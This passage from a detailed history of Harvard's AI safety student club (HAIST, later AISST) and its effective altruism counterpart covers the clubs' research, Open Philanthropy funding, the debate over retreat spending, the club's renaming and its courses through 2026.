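The 40% dropout rate also seems to conflict with the update, in which about 60 of 130 students remained, a loss of about 54%. The two figures probably cover different groups, since the survey was about HAIST, while the 130 included MIT students, who dropped out more often. If half of the 130 came from each university, a 40% loss at Harvard would imply a loss of about 68% at MIT. This is only a rough check that the figures are compatible, because the organisers didn't publish the actual split and counted the 60 before the course had finished. The course lengths differ because the clubs had planned to teach ten meetings that autumn, planned nine for the revision and released a version with eight.

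### Research and students who cared little about safety

A student who had helped start an AI safety club at the University of Southern California asked in the comments what the research programme had produced. One of the organisers guessed that there were six to ten projects with one to three students each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. They had not published anything, which is unsurprising for a programme about a month old.

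The organiser thought the projects were valuable mostly for what students learned, except in a few cases where a mentor had in effect taken on an assistant for an existing project. When pitching some of the projects, the organiser had told students that the work probably wouldn't be useful for alignment. The USC club had no experienced researchers to act as mentors, so the organiser advised it to teach machine learning skills instead. Students with poor mentoring could get frustrated and lose interest in AI safety.

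In spring 2023, The Harvard Crimson described HAIST projects on detecting unusual behaviour by AI systems and on finding the components responsible for particular behaviours. It reported 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 other students in the fellowship. It did not mention whether the projects came out of the autumn programme.

The organiser worried about AI programmes attracting students who cared little about safety, and so also gave USC some advice. They suggested that a club put more safety material at the start of a course if students were finishing it without really engaging with the subject.

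USC's club had combined AGISF with ML Safety Scholars, a more practical course built around coding projects and published papers. The students seemed to prefer the practical part, especially the coding, but many members were still not convinced that advanced AI threatened human survival this century. The HAIST organiser admitted that the Harvard and MIT clubs hadn't considered ML Safety Scholars and probably should have. After the same semester, HAIST and MAIA planned to reach the technical material sooner, while USC planned to spend more time on the case for worrying about AI.

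## The two Harvard groups since the split

By spring 2023 HCEA was calling itself Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism (HUEA). Its president was Jurkovic, who had helped start HAIST a year earlier. That spring Scott and Wall-Feng interviewed members of both clubs for their Crimson article.

### Separate clubs, shared members

They reported that HAIST was not an EA organisation, though many HUEA members worked with it and national EA funders supported it. HUEA had no AI safety programme of its own, but it still ran a reading group on *The Precipice*.

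Zazie Huml, one of HUEA's four board members, remembered the club as "only focused on longtermism and AI." Huml had found "no major initiative" in global health or international development, and only a couple of people involved with animal rights, although the Arete Fellowship taught all three subjects.

The two descriptions are compatible if Huml meant the members' interests rather than the programmes. Jurkovic guessed that more people in HUEA were working on AI than on other problems. HUEA had no AI programme, so many of them presumably did that work at HAIST. Huml was also describing the previous semester, most likely autumn 2022, when HAIST was growing fastest. So having a separate AI club did not at first make HUEA feel broader to a student who cared about something else.

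That is one person's impression, and Huml stayed. Someone in the group had promised resources to anybody who took the initiative, and Huml later led several global health projects, including a study of the sources of lead exposure in lower-income countries. Jurkovic said the club tried not to favour any world problem unfairly, and noted that other student groups, such as Harvard College Animal Advocates, covered other EA causes.

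The Harvard Crimson reported that the new club had 35 members and about 50 fellows, so it was already about as big as the old one. Jurkovic estimated that HUEA had between 20 and 50 regular participants, and one of Arete's chairs guessed that the course had around 40 fellows in autumn 2022.

EA's reputation suffered badly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed amid allegations of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised much of his fortune to EA causes. HAIST was already about seven months old, so the scandal can't explain why the club started under a different name. It may have encouraged the club to keep its distance from EA afterwards, but that is only a guess.

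### Who paid for HAIST

When Davies announced HAIST in June 2022, he thanked Juan Gil and Worldline for funding but gave no amount. Most of HAIST's later recorded funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. HUEA also got most of its money from Open Philanthropy and other large EA organisations.

At first the two clubs' finances overlapped. In February 2022, about a month before HAIST began, Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 grant to Pollack for organising the EA community at Harvard. A year later Pollack told Scott and Wall-Feng that she no longer organised for the EA group. With the foundation's approval, she had spent about $14,000 of the grant on HAIST. Of that, $7,200 went to software, and most of the rest paid for accommodation at a workshop that HAIST held with the MIT group in Arlington, Virginia.

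Almost a fifth of a grant for EA organising went to the AI safety club. Open Philanthropy, the funder, may not have seen this as much of a change. It had classed Pollack's grant under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, which suggests that it already valued EA at Harvard partly as a way of finding such people.

The office was a bigger expense. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports EA groups, to rent and refurbish a temporary space for HAIST for one year, although HAIST was not an EA organisation. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*, a copy of the foundation's grant data, dates the grant to August 2022.

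From 2023 the money went through CBAI, which is now the parent organisation of MAIA and the host of the Harvard club. Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki and Good Ventures, which is Tuna and Moskovitz's own foundation, list the following grants to it:

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Machine learning bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, and a student research programme at Harvard and MIT | Longterm Wiki |
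| After February 2023 | $151,678 | Lease of HAIST's office | Open Philanthropy |
| No date given | $143,751 | Rent of MAIA's office | Open Philanthropy |
| No date given | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and teaching, including support for both clubs | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's running costs and office | Good Ventures |
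| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of both clubs | Good Ventures |

The first office grant, the lease and the November 2023 grant total just over $950,000 for the Harvard club alone, which also received a share of the joint grants. The two large grants of late 2023 total $1,162,470, almost exactly what the clubs received together in October 2024. If each round was meant to last about a year, the clubs' funding had levelled off.

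Open Philanthropy also paid some of the organisers. In autumn 2022 it recommended $3.1 million for 116 people through its University Organizer Fellowship, an average of about $27,000 each. Three of them were at Harvard, including Davies and Nick Gabrieli, who led discussions for Arete. Davies regarded his grant as "an hourly wage", since he had given up other jobs to work on HAIST. He did not disclose the amount because he wasn't sure he was allowed to.

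### The argument over spending

Much of the criticism in the Crimson article was about a 2022 retreat. Arete fellows and the university-wide EA group spent a weekend at Essex Woods, a venue an hour north of campus that charged about $5,000 a night. Part of an Open Philanthropy grant paid for it. The programme included workshops, games and a hot tub. Scott and Wall-Feng compared the cost with a GiveWell estimate that, as they reported it, $10,000 given to the Malaria Consortium could save five lives.

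Some members were uneasy too. Jōsh Mysoré, who had finished Arete the previous autumn, noted how much EA spent on space, food and socials and asked, "What is effective about that?" The retreat's organisers had evidently expected the question, because they asked people on the feedback form how uncomfortable the spending had made them.

Levin, who was on leave as co-president of the university-wide group, replied that companies also spend money on recruitment. In his view, some problems need people much more than money, and AI safety is an extreme case. A retreat that persuades someone to work on such a problem turns money into the scarcer resource. He guessed that several people had joined EA because of a retreat and said this was "absolutely something that we would have paid this money for".

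The reasoning is sound up to a point, but it justifies HAIST's spending better than it justifies the weekend he was defending. HAIST's workshops were for students already interested in AI safety. The Arete fellows were taking a broad introductory course, and many might never work on a problem that was short of people.

It also depends on how many people a retreat influences. Daniela Shuman, one of Arete's chairs, thought $1,000 would be well spent if it got five talented people to do AI safety research instead of other AI research, or $200 a person. At that rate, two nights at Essex Woods would have to redirect about 50 people just to cover the venue. Levin would no doubt accept a much higher price, and so would anyone who accepts Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI. Someone who finds that estimate far-fetched will prefer to spend the money on malaria medicine. The organisers could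 only guess how many people a retreat influenced, so the evidence couldn't settle the matter.

In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $8.9 million for CEA to lease a separate EA office in Harvard Square for five years, with some meeting space for students. Levin and Jurkovic helped develop the project. When EA Forum users suggested names for the office, Levin argued against including "EA", saying that a nice central office would invite charges of hypocrisy.

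According to Levin, CEA had already signed the lease when Open Philanthropy put the grant under review, and by spring 2023 CEA was trying to sublet the space. This seems inconsistent with Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation USA*, which lists a grant of $7,644,020 in April 2023 for leasing and refurbishing a Harvard Square office for around 50 people. The later grant may be a reduced version of the first, perhaps to cover costs that CEA could no longer avoid. It is unclear whether anyone moved in. HAIST had a different office, which cost far less.

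### A new name and more policy work

HAIST became the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) around the turn of 2024, though the exact date is uncertain. Its funder still used the old name for the November 2023 grant, and Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* used the new one in March 2024. The club does not seem to have published a reason for the change, but it may have been related to official recognition. AISST was not yet a recognised student organisation in March 2024, though its leaders hoped it soon would be, and the new name drops "Harvard" and adds "Student". The club's web and email addresses still use the old name.

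No announcement of recognition has come to light since then. At MIT, by contrast, MAIA is a recognised student group.

By then the club had about 60 members, both undergraduates and graduate students, who worked on policy and technical research. Bashkansky, one of the organisers from autumn 2022, was director of technical programmes and ran weekend training in machine learning for members with less technical backgrounds. Gabriel Wu, the club's director, recalled telling her that he would probably go into academia. She answered that he was one of the few people who could make a difference, so he had a duty to, even if academia would be more comfortable. HUEA encouraged its members to think about careers in much the same way, so at least some of AISST's leaders still reasoned like effective altruists after the club had dropped the EA label.

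Wu also told Harvard Magazine that no Harvard class dealt with AI safety in the way the club thought about it. Harvard now offers such a class, *CS 2881 AI Safety*, which also ran in autumn 2025. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, a past guest speaker at AISST, is teaching it in autumn 2026. The current lectures cover subjects including interpretability, regulation and biosecurity, and the schedule included a Q&A with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

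### Research in summer 2024

In an account of its members' summer, AISST (2024) counted over 24 technical papers and governance works released since 1 June. Rowan Wang, an undergraduate, contributed to a paper on "circuit breakers", which detect harmful content forming inside a language model and divert the model before it produces an answer. Carson Ezell, another undergraduate, was a first author of a paper arguing that auditors can't judge whether an AI system is safe from its inputs and outputs alone, and also need access to its internal workings and to information about its training. Cole Salvador wrote a policy report on requiring developers of the largest AI systems to get a regulator's permission before building or releasing them.

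The total covers members' work whether or not they did it through the club. Several authors were doctoral students or postdocs who would have published anyway. Sam Marks, who had organised HAIST's introductory course in 2022 and now worked at Anthropic, contributed to five of the papers. The list of about 25 works also includes three on reconstructing and interpreting medical scans, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Even so, the total is a striking change from autumn 2022, when HAIST and MAIA's first research programme started so late in the term that most of its students did little research.

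Two of that summer's projects involved Jurkovic, who had gone from president of HUEA to deputy director of AISST. He and Wu surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates about AI, and 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About as many expected AI to surpass humans in almost every respect within 30 years. The club didn't explain how it had found the respondents, so the survey may over-represent students interested in the subject. Jurkovic also interned at METR, which measures how well AI systems can carry out tasks on their own.

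### AISST in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2024 and spring 2025, the club also ran a series of talks on AI governance with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, according to the centre's *Student Leaders In AI*. In its leaflet for the 2025–26 academic year, *Get Involved @ BKC*, the centre recommended AISST to students alongside its own programmes and described the club as a community of "technical, law, and policy students".

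On an undated page for applicants, AISST says it has around 95 members from the College and the schools of engineering, arts and sciences, government, law and business. This is a much wider group than the undergraduates Davies first invited. AISST normally expects applicants to have finished one of its introductory courses, a stricter requirement than the original one of considering a career in alignment.

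AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* and the policy fellowship each ran for eight weeks in spring 2026. The technical course is for students who know the basics of machine learning and does not cover governance. The policy course covers topics such as export controls on computer chips, legal liability for AI developers, and whether to pause AI development, pursue American dominance or cooperate internationally. Each course has attracted more than 100 applicants at a time and accepted about half, and students can take both. In autumn 2022, HAIST and MAIA's governance groups had started with 15 people between them.

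AISST also still recruits through EA channels. A notice on the EA Forum, *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, invited applications for the club's summer 2025 courses. Its page on a donation site, *AISST*, lists two donors, including Trevor Levin.

AISST's closest ties are with MAIA. As of autumn 2026, MAIA's *Get Involved* calls AISST its sister organisation and directs students interested in policy to the Harvard fellowship. The two clubs run weekend retreats together every semester. CAIAC, a student group that attended the April 2025 retreat, listed speakers from OpenAI, METR, Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Marks, who returned as a guest. The retreat took place at Essex Woods, where the Arete fellows had spent their much-criticised weekend three years earlier.

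These retreats have become a regular part of CBAI's work. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Workshops and Events Lead*, describes five Harvard–MIT workshops a year in Essex, each with about 40 participants and ten guests. A copy on the jobs site Teal includes a plan to increase the number of workshops to eight. The organisers and their funder evidently still think retreats are worth the money, despite the doubts about the evidence.

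### HUEA in the same years

HUEA has kept its broad introduction to EA, the Arete Fellowship. In autumn 2025, Harvard EA offered it to students from every Harvard school as seven two-hour meetings in groups of five to eight. Fellows spent about half of each meeting reading and most of the rest in discussion.

This was a change from spring 2023, when the fellows whom Scott and Wall-Feng observed had done the reading beforehand and struggled to remember some of it. The new format closely resembles HAIST's, and HUEA may have borrowed it. But Harvard's Precipice Fellowship also set aside an hour of each meeting for reading, so the idea could have come from within EA.

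HUEA's stated aim is still to help members decide which problems matter most and then find careers working on them. In early 2026 the club advertised weekly dinners, talks, retreats, conference trips, and socials that regularly drew effective altruists from around ten universities.

The more significant addition is the Impact Research Initiative, an eight-week programme in which Harvard and MIT students choose from AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare. HUEA had no AI safety programme in 2023. It now offers research in the subject alongside other causes, including those Huml had found neglected.

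In *Harvard-MIT Impact Research Initiative Mentor Search* (Duckson), the programme's director asked for mentors for a round running from February to May 2025. Each mentor would propose a question and meet a team of two or three students every week, for about 20 hours over the semester. The best paper would win $1,500. HAIST had set up its first research projects in much the same way. Duckson had the ambitious goal of making the eight-week HUEA projects "genuinely useful rather than purely educational".
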